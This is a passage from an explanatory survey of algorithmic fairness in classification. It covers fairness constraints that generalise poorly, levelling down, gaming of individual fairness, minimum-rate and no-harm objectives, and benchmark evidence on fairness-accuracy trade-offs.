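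Song and colleagues add that the weight on the fairness term, λ, has an upper limit. Suppose the groups are the same size and an applicant from group A has a 20% chance of repaying. Once the score is very low, reducing it by another point adds about 0.2 to the expected log loss and takes λ/2 off the weighted fairness term. If λ is above 0.4, the total loss keeps falling as the score goes to minus infinity, so no model minimises it.

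### Constraints that hold only on the training data

Even a constraint on the true rates can fail on new applicants, because the rates in a sample are partly chance. Yao and colleagues show that the variance of the measured gap in acceptance rates is at most:

¼ × (1/size of group A + 1/size of group B)

With 100 people in each group, the typical error in the measured gap between the groups is at most about 7 percentage points. With 190 people in one group and 10 in the other, it can reach 16 points. Training makes the problem worse because it selects a model that looks fair on this sample, partly by fitting chance patterns in it.

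Yao and colleagues found that resampling the training data to equalise group sizes made models fairer on new data, though sometimes less accurate. Discarding members of the larger group wastes data, and duplicating members of the smaller group adds no new information about it.

Equalized odds is particularly hard to enforce on large neural networks because they can classify every training example correctly. Their training error rates are then zero for every group, which leaves no disparity for the constraint to correct, even if the error rates on new people are very unequal.

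*Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) proposes splitting the data into two parts. The model learns from one part, and the algorithm uses the other to measure violations and set the Lagrange multipliers. The second part influences the model only through those few multipliers, so the model has little opportunity to overfit it. The paper's bound on the difference between violations on the second part and on new people depends on the number of constraints and records, but not on the complexity of the model. With four constraints, 10,000 records and losses between 0 and 1, the difference is at most about 0.04 with 95% probability.

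In an artificial task designed to encourage overfitting, the model had to find at least 97% of the positive cases. Using separate parts of the data to fit the model and to enforce this target brought models closer to the target on new cases than using all the data for both. Accuracy was slightly lower, since the model had fewer examples to learn from. The benefit was greatest for the largest network and smallest for linear models.

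*FIFA* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) changes the task loss instead. During training, it subtracts a number from the score of the correct answer, so the network has to be right by a wider margin. The margin is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of examples with that label, so a label with one sixteenth of the examples gets roughly twice the margin. Within each label, the smaller group can get an extra margin. The network does not need group membership as an input when making predictions.

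They trained a network to recognise blond hair in CelebA photographs, with an equalized odds constraint between men and women. Balanced error is the average of the error rates for the two labels:

| Task loss | Violation in training | Violation on new photographs | Balanced error on new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log loss | 6.7% | 20.3% | 7.7% |
| Margins based on label | 2.3% | 5.4% | 9.2% |
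| Margins based on label and group | 5.3% | 2.8% | 10.7% |

The last column is calculated from the average of balanced error and violation, which the paper reports. The margins removed most of the unfairness on new photographs but raised the balanced error by about three percentage points. Deng and colleagues chose each method's settings based on its results on the new photographs, and their own method had more settings to adjust, so the table probably makes it look better than it is. With logistic regression, the violation on new people fell from 6.7% to 2.8% in the Adult data but hardly changed in the Dutch census.

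### Checks that expose a constant classifier

A model may have a small fairness gap on new data because it has stopped using its input. The easiest check is to compare its error rate with that of the best constant classifier, as Lohaus and colleagues did. On the Adult dataset, a model with a 24% error rate does no better than predicting a low income for everyone. Balanced error makes the comparison easier because it is 50% for all classifiers that ignore their input, including those that predict at random, whatever the base rates.

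Developers should also report the acceptance rate in each group, since the gap is zero whether both rates are 0%, 40% or 100%. They can use true and false positive rates to check whether the model distinguishes repayers from defaulters. If 40% of repayers and 40% of defaulters get loans in both groups, the model does no better than choosing at random, but developers couldn't tell this from the acceptance rates or the gap.

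The spread of scores helps show what went wrong. In the example with eight applicants, adding 4 to every score makes the lender accept everyone, but the scores still range from 1 to 7. If applicants with higher scores still repay more often, the lender can recover a useful classifier by moving the threshold, and then has to check the gap again. If everyone has the same score, no threshold will help, and the developer has to retrain with a smaller fairness weight or a looser limit. A plot of each group's scores can also show whether a few extreme scores make the averages equal while most of the decisions remain unfair.

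## Can a model reach equality by serving people worse?

A lender that rejects every applicant satisfies the main fairness criteria, but its error rate shows that its model is useless. It is harder to say whether the model is also unfair. The same question arises for models far more accurate than a constant classifier, because they too can satisfy a fairness criterion by making more mistakes about people they used to serve well. Critics call this levelling down, because it reaches equality by making some people worse off and nobody better off.

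### Universal rejection

Fleisher, in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, describes a college admissions system that recommends rejecting every application. Like any constant classifier, it satisfies individual fairness because it treats similar people similarly, yet students who could have succeeded at college have good reason to complain. In another example, the makers of a tool that predicts reoffending add the same large amount to everyone's risk score. The differences between people's scores stay the same, so the tool still satisfies individual fairness, but everyone now looks more dangerous for no reason. Fleisher concludes that treating similar people similarly may be necessary for fairness but is not sufficient.

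Dwork and colleagues could answer that they always meant individual fairness to be paired with a loss function. Rejecting everyone would then count as fair, but nobody would choose it. That settles the practical worry but not Fleisher's, which is about what the criterion guarantees. The loss function also usually measures costs to the institution, so if bad loans are expensive enough, rejecting everyone minimises the lender's loss, and applicants who would have repaid have the same complaint as before.

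In *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, Räz (2023) adds that universal rejection need not be discrimination in the sense of putting people at a relative disadvantage because of their group. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) borrow a distinction from philosophy between comparative justice, which concerns how people fare relative to others, and non-comparative justice, which concerns whether they get what they deserve. Rejecting everyone is just in the comparative sense but unjust in the non-comparative sense. Most fairness losses measure only comparative justice.

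### Gaming the similarity condition

Rejecting every applicant hurts everyone, but Räz shows that a lender can also satisfy individual fairness while hurting one group in particular. This is possible because scores that satisfy individual fairness still satisfy it after any change that leaves no two applicants' scores further apart.

Suppose 40 of the 100 applicants in group A and 10 of the 100 in group B score between 0.4 and 0.5, with an average of 0.45, and 30 people in each group score higher. The lender can flatten the range by giving everyone in it a score of 0.4 and taking 0.1 off every higher score. Group A's average falls by 0.05 and group B's by 0.035. The lender can lower the averages twice as much, by 0.10 and 0.07, by "folding" the range. This reverses the order of the scores within it, so stronger applicants rank below weaker ones. A score of 0.5 becomes 0.3, a score of 0.4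 stays the same, and every score above the range falls by 0.2.

Both tricks leave most of the model's accuracy intact, so requiring accuracy may not prevent them. They work only if the groups' scores have different distributions. Räz recommends adding a group criterion and, in some settings, requiring the model to preserve the order of applicants. The order requirement would rule out folding but not flattening.

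The condition also places no limit on a model if every two people are at distance 1. Räz points out that someone could justify those distances by citing a detail unique to each application, such as a fingerprint.

Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, argues that a group criterion called base rate tracking avoids some of the Lipschitz condition's conceptual problems. It requires the difference between the groups' average scores to match the difference between their base rates. In the loan example the base rates differ by 0.30, so a constant score fails. Fleisher's inflated risk scores could still pass, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the difference between the averages unchanged.

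### Why accuracy does not prevent levelling down

A parity constraint can leave the better-served group worse off without helping the other group, even when the developer chooses the most accurate model that meets the constraint. In an earlier example, the best equalized-odds adjustment made the lender's decisions less accurate in group A and changed nothing for group B.

Mittelstadt and colleagues trace the problem to the decisions that can be changed with the least loss of accuracy. Rejecting a group A applicant who has a 51% chance of repaying lowers the expected number of correct decisions by only 0.02, while accepting a group B applicant with a 30% chance lowers it by 0.40. An accuracy-maximising method therefore closes part of the gap by rejecting borderline applicants in group A, even if the developer meant to help group B.

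Their main example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The hospital can start by moving Black patients whose risk is uncertain from "low risk" to "high risk". This catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary check-ups. If a gap remains when the false alarms become too numerous to accept, the hospital can close it only by moving some white patients to "low risk". That leaves more of their cancers undetected without helping any Black patient.

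Mittelstadt and colleagues object that reaching equality this way harms people needlessly wherever accuracy is valuable to them, as in medicine. They also think it shows a lack of equal concern and wastes a chance to improve the position of disadvantaged groups. One of their legal precedents comes from Jackson, Mississippi, which closed its public swimming pools in response to a desegregation order. The US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. Black and white residents then had equal access to pools, but the city had made clear that it preferred closing the pools to integrating them.

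Some critics object to choosing models by the gap between groups, particularly since developers often report only that number. A gap that shrinks from 20 points to 5 may mean that the worse-off group gained 15 points or that the better-off group lost 15. These critics don't object to measuring gaps, which can warn a developer that a model is harming one group.

### Evidence from images, medicine and tables

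The clearest measurements come from computer vision. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) tested seven existing fairness methods on photographs from CelebA. The networks recognised 13 attributes, such as eyeglasses or a smile, and the two groups were people labelled male in the dataset and everyone else. The table shows averages for two of the methods, each with its own baseline. One penalises the squared difference between the groups' average scores on positive examples, and the other, FairMixup, trains on blends of examples from the two groups.

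| Model | Gap in true positive rates | True positive rate, better and worse group | Accuracy, better and worse group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.5 points | 73.9%, 61.3% | 94.5%, 90.1% |
| With fairness penalty | 3.8 points | 56.1%, 52.3% | 94.4%, 87.9% |
| Ordinary network, FairMixup's settings | 8.0 points | 80.9%, 72.9% | 93.9%, 91.4% |
| With FairMixup | 3.6 points | 47.9%, 44.3% | 90.4%, 86.4% |

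The penalty removed 70% of the gap, but the network then recognised fewer positive cases in both groups. This is worse than ordinary levelling down, in which the disadvantaged group keeps what it had. All seven methods lowered accuracy for the worse-served group, although two of them raised that group's true positive rate.

Zietlow and colleagues blame the problem described earlier, that a large network makes too few training errors for a constraint on them to have much to correct. Anything that makes the network worse on new images can still narrow the gap.

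Medical models show a similar pattern. In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) tested a penalty on differences between groups' predictions, using several healthcare databases, outcomes and patient characteristics. In almost every case, the penalty worsened multiple measures of performance within the groups.

For data in tables, such as credit and census records, the evidence is more mixed. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, applied eight methods to 32 combinations of dataset, protected attribute and model. Across the resulting 256 cases, the privileged group's selection rate, meaning the share who got the favourable decision, fell significantly in 52.0% and rose in 7.4%. The unprivileged group's rate rose in 64.1% and fell in 3.1%. They describe this as a zero-sum exchange instead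 of levelling down. The averages for three of the methods were:

| Method | Selection rate, privileged | Selection rate, unprivileged | True positive rate, privileged | True positive rate, unprivileged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9% | 34.8% | 70.4% | 60.5% |
| Reweighting the data | 44.6% | 38.5% | 64.6% | 66.1% |
| Adversarial training | 46.2% | 35.4% | 65.4% | 64.9% |
| Equalized-odds adjustment | 46.5% | 39.2% | 66.0% | 63.1% |

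These figures count every favourable decision as a benefit, including mistaken ones. The unprivileged group's false positive rate also rose in 60.9% of cases. If the decision is whether to grant a loan, some of the additional people approved by mistake will default.

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, found levelling down in tabular data. The study used four prediction tasks from US census surveys and compared subgroups defined by race and sex together. Equalized-odds thresholds lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points for both the population and the worst-off subgroup. Balanced error rose by 5.7 points for the population and 3.2 points for the worst-off subgroup. Tomar attributes this to a limit that Hardt and colleagues identified, which is that shared error rates can be no better than the least predictable group allows.

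Few developers would deploy most of those models, because only 1.7% of the cases in which the thresholds narrowed a race or sex gap kept accuracy within one point of the ordinary model. In 61.7% of these remaining cases, some subgroup fared worse by Tomar's measures. The same was true in 55.0% of comparisons between ordinary models that differed only in their random seed, and the difference between the two rates is within the range expected from chance.

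The two tabular studies are compatible. A group that receives more loans, including loans its members cannot repay, gains on Chen and colleagues' measures but can lose on Tomar's. Tomar also compared around a dozen subgroups at once, and equalising a pair of error rates across that many groups is likely to require worse rates than equalising them across two.

A loss for the better-off group is levelling down only if it was unnecessary. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory code of Fairlearn, a popular fairness toolkit, on the Adult census data, and women, the disadvantaged group, gained while men lost. They accepted that this did not show whether the men's loss was necessary. In a further test, they gave women the acceptance rate they would have had under demographic parity and left the decisions about men unchanged. The result was more accurate than demographic parity, so the men's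 loss had not been necessary for the women's gain. The women's acceptance rate was still lower than the men's.

### When might levelling down be justified?

Some egalitarians think inequality is bad in itself, even when removing it helps nobody. The usual objection is that an outcome cannot be better in any respect if it is better for no one. On this view, abolishing public housing would not be an improvement in any respect, even though it would end inequality in who gets it. Most egalitarians also care about welfare, so they can answer that levelling down makes an outcome better in one respect but worse overall. A developer who takes this position could accept slightly worse predictions for group A in return for equal error rates, but would have to argue that the gain in equality justifies the loss in accuracy.

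A stronger reply is that some benefits are scarce. Suppose the lender can afford only the 83 loans it made in the original example, 58 in group A and 25 in group B. Equal acceptance rates would give each group 41 or 42 loans, and every loan that group A loses would go to someone in group B. The fixed number also rules out accepting or rejecting everyone, though a lottery for the 83 loans would still satisfy demographic parity. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept such cases but deny that accuracy is usually scarce in this way, because detecting one patient's cancer does not stop a hospital from detecting another's. Accuracy can become scarce if the hospital has a limited number of scans.

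The better-off group's position may also be unjust. If a college requires a degree from a school that admitted only men, some men lose places when it drops the requirement, but they had no fair claim to that advantage. Levelling down can even be a temporary tactic. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts considered whether same-sex couples could marry. A developer could similarly refuse to give a company a model that works well only for its most profitable customers. Mittelstadt and colleagues reply that these defences depend on a particular history and goal, which developers seldom investigate. Most levelling down happens by accident, because training worsens results for the better-off group wherever doing so reduces accuracy least.

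### Objectives that do not reward degradation

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with a minimum:

minimise task loss(f), subject to rate(f, group) ≥ m for every group

The rate can be the acceptance rate, the true positive rate or any other rate that protects people from the harm in question, and every group's rate must be at least m. Lowering one group's rate never helps to meet this constraint. The method adjusts a separate threshold for each group, tries many combinations, and keeps those that no other combination beats on both accuracy and the minimum rate. On the Adult data, raising the minimum acceptance rate lifted women's rate until it reached men's, and then both rose together.

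Requiring a minimum rate for each group usually reduces accuracy more than demographic parity does for the same gap. To bring group B up to group A's 58% acceptance rate, the lender in the loan example must make 33 more loans in group B. Only 12 of the people in group B without a loan would repay one, so at least 21 of the new borrowers would default. Accepting everyone also satisfies any minimum acceptance rate or true positive rate, so this constraint has a useless solution too.

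Minimising the worst group's error rate avoids that solution, since accepting everyone produces many errors. Zietlow and colleagues adapted this minimax objective to image networks:

1. Start with the original training images and a second set that is a copy of them.
2. Draw each training example from the original set with a fixed probability, and otherwise from the second set.
3. Update the network on those examples.
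4. Measure accuracy in each group on images held out from training, and find the group with the lowest.
5. Create new images for that group and add them to the second set. An image generator blends a photograph with similar ones that have the same label.
6. Return to step 2.

With two groups, accuracy in the worse-served group rose from 90.1% to 90.4%, but that group's true positive rate fell from 61.3% to 59.8%, and the gap in true positive rates grew from 12.5 to 14.3 points. Adding synthetic images for everyone worked almost as well as targeting the weaker group. Targeting mattered more with four groups, defined by both gender and the attribute to be recognised. In tests with 160,000 training images, it raised accuracy in the worst of the four groups from 61.7% to 68.1% and cut the gap from 22.0 to 12.3 points, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%.

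Harming the better-off group does not lower a minimax loss, but it may not raise it either. If group B's error rate cannot go below 33%, a model with a 20% error rate in group A has the same minimax loss as a model with a 33% error rate in both groups. The developer needs a second objective, such as average error, to choose between them. Some groups' outcomes may remain unpredictable however much data is collected.

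A no-harm constraint forbids the damage directly:

error(f, group) ≤ error(original model, group) for every group

The original model always satisfies this requirement, so the developer can keep that model if they find no better one. Chen, Li and colleagues tried a simple approach with a similar aim, applying a fairness method only to decisions about the unprivileged group. The privileged group kept its benefits, overall accuracy was similar to that from applying the method to everyone, and the overall selection rate rose by an average of only 0.01. Like group-specific thresholds, this approach requires the lender to treat people differently according to their group.

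When errors are not the main concern, fixing the total amount of a benefit that a model gives out can help. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a platform that shows high-stakes advertisements while other advertisers compete for the same users. When this competition had a large effect, a fairness constraint led the platform to show the advertisements less often, and no group gained. Keeping the total number of showings fixed ensured that at least one group benefited. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) warns that a settlement covering Meta's real advertisements lacks such a condition.

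No-harm constraints preserve any advantage the original model gave, even an unjust one. They can also make equality impossible. In the case where equalized odds cut group A's accuracy from 80% to 64%, no adjustment of the model's decisions satisfies both constraints, because 64% is the highest accuracy group A can have at any pair of error rates that group B can reach.

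## How much accuracy do fairness objectives cost in measured comparisons?

Estimates of the accuracy lost to fairness objectives range from less than a percentage point to more than half of a model's advantage over a constant classifier, and some studies report a gain. Part of the loss is unavoidable under demographic parity, which forces errors whenever base rates differ between groups. The rest depends on the fairness criterion, the data and how researchers measure accuracy.

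### The errors that parity forces

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that if a classifier satisfies demographic parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates:

error(A) + error(B) ≥ |base rate(A) − base rate(B)|

If 60% of group A would repay and the lender accepts 45% of the group, it must turn down at least 15 repayers out of every 100 people. In general, a group's error rate is at least the distance between its acceptance rate and its base rate. Demographic parity gives both groups the same acceptance rate, and the distances from that rate to the two base rates add up to at least the difference between the base rates. The two groups' error rates must therefore add up to at least that difference too.

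In the loan example, the base rates are 60% and 30%, so if the lender accepts both groups at the same rate, their error rates add up to at least 30 percentage points, and at least one group has an error rate of 15% or more. Even a lender that could predict repayment perfectly would have to make at least 30 mistakes on its 200 applicants. It could accept 45% of each group and make 15 mistakes in each, or accept 60% of each group and make all 30 in group B. If the lender tolerates a gap of 10 points between the acceptance rates, the minimum falls to 20 mistakes.

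The bound holds for every training method, but it does not show how much accuracy an imperfect model would lose. The lender's original model has error rates of 22% and 19%, which already add up to more than 30 points. The bound also gives both groups equal weight, whatever their size. If group B made up a tenth of the applicants, the perfect predictor could be changed to accept 60% of each group with an error rate of 30% in group B and 3% overall.

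A constant classifier sometimes reaches the bound. If everyone in group A would repay and nobody in group B would, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 100 percentage points, and accepting everyone gives exactly 100.

Menon and Williamson showed that the accuracy an imperfect model loses under demographic parity depends on how closely an applicant's chance of repaying is aligned with their chance of belonging to one of the groups. If applications contain no information about group, the most accurate rule already accepts the groups at equal rates, so requiring parity does not reduce accuracy. The loss is large if the details that predict repayment also predict group.

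Equalized odds and equal accuracy across groups both permit a perfect classifier. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) presents equal accuracy as an alternative to demographic parity for that reason. Equalized odds lowers accuracy when outcomes are uncertain, because the lender can use only error rates that it can achieve in every group. In the loan example, requiring exactly equal error rates lowered accuracy from 79.5% to 72.9%. Accuracy was 74.8% with a tolerance of 5 points on each error rate, and 76.7% with a tolerance of 10 points.

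A tolerance also makes it easier to satisfy several criteria together. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022) start from the fact that a group's base rate and two error rates determine its accuracy. If a lender accepts 75% of repayers and rejects 85% of defaulters in both groups, it is right about 79% of group A and 82% of group B. A tolerance of 3 points therefore allows it to satisfy both equalized odds and equal accuracy. On five real datasets, Bell and colleagues found many models that met several criteria approximately. But their formula only identifies which combinations of rates are mathematically possible, including those a fair coin would produce.

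### When a fairness constraint raises accuracy

All these measurements of lost accuracy assume that the labels are correct. If past records understate how often group B repays, a fairness constraint can partly correct for this. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) studies two kinds of bias. Under-representation removes some of group B's positive cases from the records, and labelling bias marks some of the group's positive cases as negative.

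Suppose each group has 900 past applicants, and that the best possible classifier accepts half of each group and is right two thirds of the time. The lender has lost the records of two thirds of group B's repayers:

| Applicants in each group | Would repay | Would default | Group B repayers still in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the best classifier | 300 | 150 | 100 |
| Rejected by the best classifier | 150 | 300 | 50 |

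The records now contain 100 repayers and 150 defaulters among the group B applicants whom the best classifier would accept. Ordinary training therefore produces a classifier that rejects everyone in group B. Its true accuracy in that group is 50%, when it could have been 67%.

Under equal opportunity, a lender that rejects all of group B must also reject all the repayers in group A. That makes 600 mistakes on the biased records. The best classifier makes 500, and it meets the constraint even on those records because it accepts two thirds of the repayers in group A and two thirds of the recorded repayers in group B. Constrained training therefore picks the best classifier.

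With the fairness objective, accuracy falls from 70% to 67% on the biased records but rises from 58% to 67% on the full population. Someone who tested both models only on the biased records would therefore conclude that fairness reduced accuracy.

The method fails if the biased group is too large. If group B had more than three times as many applicants as group A, rejecting everyone would make fewer mistakes on the records than the best classifier does. The most accurate model that satisfied equal opportunity would then be a constant classifier. Blum and Stangl prove that this cannot happen, however severe the bias, if group B is at most a quarter of the population and the best classifier is wrong less than a third of the time.

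Equalized odds also corrects under-representation but not labelling bias, because accepting a repayer recorded as a defaulter counts as a false positive. Demographic parity corrects neither bias, because the records contain too few positive cases from group B, and the best classifier no longer accepts equal shares of the two recorded groups. Giving more weight to group B's recorded repayers corrects either bias on its own, but can fail when both are present.

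The proof also assumes that the groups have the same true base rate, that the best classifier is equally accurate in both, and that the bias affects all of group B's positive cases at random. The records alone can't show whether these assumptions hold, because they may look the same if group B really does repay less often. In that case, the constraint may reduce accuracy.

*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) tested fairness methods on a dataset of 856 school students that has two sets of labels: people's predictions of how the students would do, which are assumed to be biased, and the students' actual results. The models learned from the predictions. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against those predictions but more accurate when measured against the actual results. The methods with the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the predictions did worse on the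 actual results. Few datasets have both kinds of label, and most of those are small, so nobody knows how common this reversal is.

*How to be fair?* (2024) calls the trade-off between fairness and accuracy false because researchers measure both on data they assume to be biased. That argument applies only where the labels are wrong. Whether a loan was repaid is a more reliable label than a manager's opinion of a job applicant.

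### Thresholds compared with fairness training

By 2023, hundreds of papers had claimed to improve on Hardt and colleagues' method of adjusting a finished model. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) tested those claims with about 11,000 models on six datasets. Five came from US census surveys and had 0.6 to 2.3 million records each. The main experiments compared four racial groups under equalized odds.

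For each dataset, one study combined four ordinary learning algorithms with five fairness methods that change the data or the training. It trained each of the 20 resulting combinations, which included the ordinary algorithms on their own, with 50 random settings. It then took the most accurate model and chose thresholds for each group to meet a range of fairness limits. At every level of fairness, the adjusted model matched or beat all the others, within statistical uncertainty.

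"Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness" attributes earlier claims that new methods beat thresholding to two mistakes. Some comparisons allowed the new method some difference between groups but required exact equality from thresholding. Some also used different underlying models, so a method could win because its model produced better scores.

"Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness" introduced "unprocessing" to separate the effect of a fairness constraint from differences in how informative models' scores are. Unprocessing takes a model trained for fairness and resets its thresholds to maximise accuracy, ignoring fairness. Suppose one model is 82% accurate with a fairness gap of 0.20, and another is 80% accurate with a gap of 0.05. Neither is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises the second model's accuracy only to 81%, its scores are less informative than the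 first model's, and adjusting the first model to a gap of 0.05 will probably leave it more than 80% accurate.

On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate model after unprocessing had been trained with a fairness method. On those tasks, the fairness methods had therefore produced better scores, which thresholds could use. One possible reason is that some fairness methods take much longer to train. The reductions algorithm, for example, took about ten times as long as ordinary training.

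Cruz and Hardt tested data in tables, not images or text, and ordinary models probably come close to the best possible scores on such data. Sakata and Fukuchi train a model so that thresholds work better on it. Their method consistently gave a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy than applying thresholds to an ordinary model. They also cite a 2017 proof that adjusting a finished model cannot always reach the best accuracy possible under equalized odds.

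### Small costs in public programmes

An earlier field study found almost no cost. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, examined four programmes that could help only a fixed number of cases:

| Programme | Places | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach for people at risk of jail, Kansas | 500 people | Race and ethnicity |
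| Housing inspections, San Jose | Too few for all 4,500 properties | Richer and poorer areas |
| Support for students at risk of dropping out, El Salvador | 10,000 students | Over-age students and others |
| Help for school funding requests, DonorsChoose | 1,000 requests | Richer and poorer schools |

The first three were real projects with government agencies, while the fourth used public data. In each, the researchers lowered the threshold for one group and raised it for the other until both had the same true positive rate, keeping the number of places fixed. They chose the thresholds on past data and tested them on a later period.

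Before the adjustment, true positive rates were between 50% and 250% higher in one group than in the other. The adjustment greatly reduced these disparities. Precision, the share of selected cases that needed help, changed by less than one percentage point in every programme. None of these changes in precision was statistically significant, but with only a few test periods, that alone is weak evidence that the adjustment had no effect on precision.

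The fixed number of places helps explain this. Suppose an agency moves 50 of its 500 places from one group to the other, and the people who gain places are 5 percentage points less likely to need help than those who lose them. The agency would expect to reach 2.5 fewer people in need, so precision would fall by half a percentage point. The models were still about twice as precise as random selection in three of the programmes, and more than four times as precise in Kansas.

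These programmes equalised true positive rates among a small number of people with the highest scores. The results don't show that a bank that decides on every applicant could equalise acceptance rates with little loss of accuracy.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*, assembled 44 tabular datasets and paired them with different protected attributes to make 136 test cases. They ran seven fairness methods and an ordinary logistic regression on every case, with five random splits of the data, for a total of 5,440 models.

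In many cases, the methods changed fairness or performance by 0.01 or less. Larger improvements in fairness often came with lower accuracy. No method was consistently the best, and rankings varied a lot between cases. Zemel and colleagues' fair representations often ranked well but sometimes failed completely, in some cases because the processed data contained only one label.

Simson and colleagues then trained models to predict how each method would change the equalized odds gap on a given dataset. How well the other features predicted group membership was important for all seven methods. The difference in base rates was critical for some methods and almost irrelevant for others.

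For images, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, trained ordinary networks with many different settings on each of seven datasets. As the baseline, they chose the network whose accuracy in the two groups came closest to the best value seen for each group. They counted a fairness method as successful only if it narrowed the gap between the groups without lowering accuracy in either.

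Most fairness methods did not reliably beat this baseline. The exception was data augmentation, which trains the network on randomly altered copies of its images and often improved both fairness and accuracy. The learning rate and the optimiser, which is the algorithm that updates the network, also had a clear effect on fairness. Researchers who leave these settings at their defaults can therefore credit a fairness method with gains that ordinary tuning would have achieved.

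Tan and colleagues also tested general-purpose models that answer questions about images. These models, released in 2024 and 2025 and since superseded, were more accurate on average than the specialised networks but had similar gaps between groups. Larger versions were not much fairer.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies measure different criteria, and a method can improve one while harming another. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, trained models on the Adult data to predict high incomes while an attacker made small changes to numbers such as age and working hours. One small neural network predicted high incomes for men more often than for women, by 18.9 percentage points. A limit on the gap in average scores reduced this difference to 9.6 points. But the true positive rate, which equal opportunity compares between groups, was 9.9 points higher for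 men before the limit and 9.8 points higher for women after it, so that gap stayed almost the same size.

The measured loss of accuracy also depends on whether methods are judged on yes-or-no decisions or on scores. Defrance and colleagues compared ten methods on census data about public health insurance, and group-specific thresholds did very well on decisions. They judged scores by the chance that a random positive case scored above a random negative one. On that measure, thresholds reached only about 68% to 70%, because many people with the same decision could no longer be ranked against each other. A penalty designed for scores kept the original model's 81%.

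Chance is another reason. In Rivas and Frank's experiment, a logistic regression with the same limit had a true positive rate 2.7 points higher for women, averaged over three runs. The standard deviation between runs was 5.1 points, so a single run could easily have shown a higher rate for either sex. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) tested thresholds on a heart disease dataset and several slightly different versions of it, and the equalized odds gap ranged from 0.03 to 0.25.

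Many papers also use the same few datasets. According to *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, most methods for balancing those two kinds of fairness are tested on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. German Credit has 1,000 records from the 1970s, and an encoding problem makes it impossible to recover each person's sex accurately. Cruz and Hardt left out COMPAS because its data was collected with errors and some of its features reveal the outcome. A difference of one percentage point on such data is weak evidence of a method's value to a lender today.

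### Equal fairness, with a constant as the floor

A model with 78% accuracy and a large gap isn't necessarily better or worse than one with 75% accuracy and a small gap. Defrance and colleagues therefore set a limit on unfairness and recorded the highest accuracy each method achieved within it. In the health insurance task, they limited the relative difference between any group's acceptance rate and the overall rate. They checked groups defined by sex, age and race, one attribute at a time. The ordinary model was 78.8% accurate.

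| Largest deviation allowed | Group-specific thresholds | Reductions algorithm | Eight other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78.9% | 72.3% | 78.6% to 78.9% for seven, one failed |
| 30% | 78.3% | 72.3% | None met the limit |
| 10% | 77.5% | 49.6% | None met the limit |

With a loose limit on unfairness, most methods look equally good and fairness doesn't appear to reduce accuracy. Only two methods meet a strict limit. One of them, the reductions algorithm, has an average accuracy below 50%. When there are two possible answers, a constant classifier that always gives the more common one is right at least half the time.

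Few studies compare fairness methods with a constant classifier. Hort and colleagues counted the baselines in 308 experiments and found that 254 compared the fairness method with the original model. Only four publications used a constant classifier as a baseline.

Fairea, a benchmarking tool from 2021, compares fairness methods with a baseline made by replacing a random share of the original model's predictions with the most common answer. Replacing half of them halves the gap between groups, and replacing all of them produces a constant classifier. The baseline is therefore a line from the original model to the constant, and any developer can reach a point on it without a fairness method. According to *Towards Better Fairness-Utility Trade-off* (2023), Fairea grades a method that improves fairness but lowers accuracy as "good" if it is above the line and "bad" if it is below.

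The same test can be applied to the results of Lohaus and colleagues, whose SearchFair method reduced the demographic parity gap to 0.01. On CelebA, a model trained with a linear surrogate had an error rate of 15% and a gap of 0.17. Randomly replacing its predictions with a constant until the gap was 0.01 would raise the error rate to about 46%, far above SearchFair's 17%. On Adult, random replacement would give an error rate of about 24%, the same as SearchFair's, so SearchFair's loss of six percentage points of accuracy was no smaller than the loss from random replacement.

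Fairea's trade-off line only works for performance measures that cover both classes. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) used Fairea to test 17 methods and had to leave out measures such as the share of majority-class cases that a model identifies correctly. Replacing predictions with the majority class raises that share, so there is no trade-off to compare against.

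Balanced accuracy is 100% minus the balanced error, so its floor is always 50%. These are Rivas and Frank's results under the strongest attack, averaged over three runs. The limit applies to the square of the gap in average scores, and the gaps shown are in acceptance rates:

| Limit | Logistic regression: gap | Logistic regression: balanced accuracy | Neural network: gap | Neural network: balanced accuracy |
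|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.2 points | 71.9% | 18.9 points | 74.2% |
| 0.025 | 15.4 points | 70.7% | 14.8 points | 73.1% |
| 0.015 | 9.2 points | 67.3% | 9.6 points | 71.1% |
| 0.005 | 0.3 points | 59.0% | 2.9 points | 67.0% |

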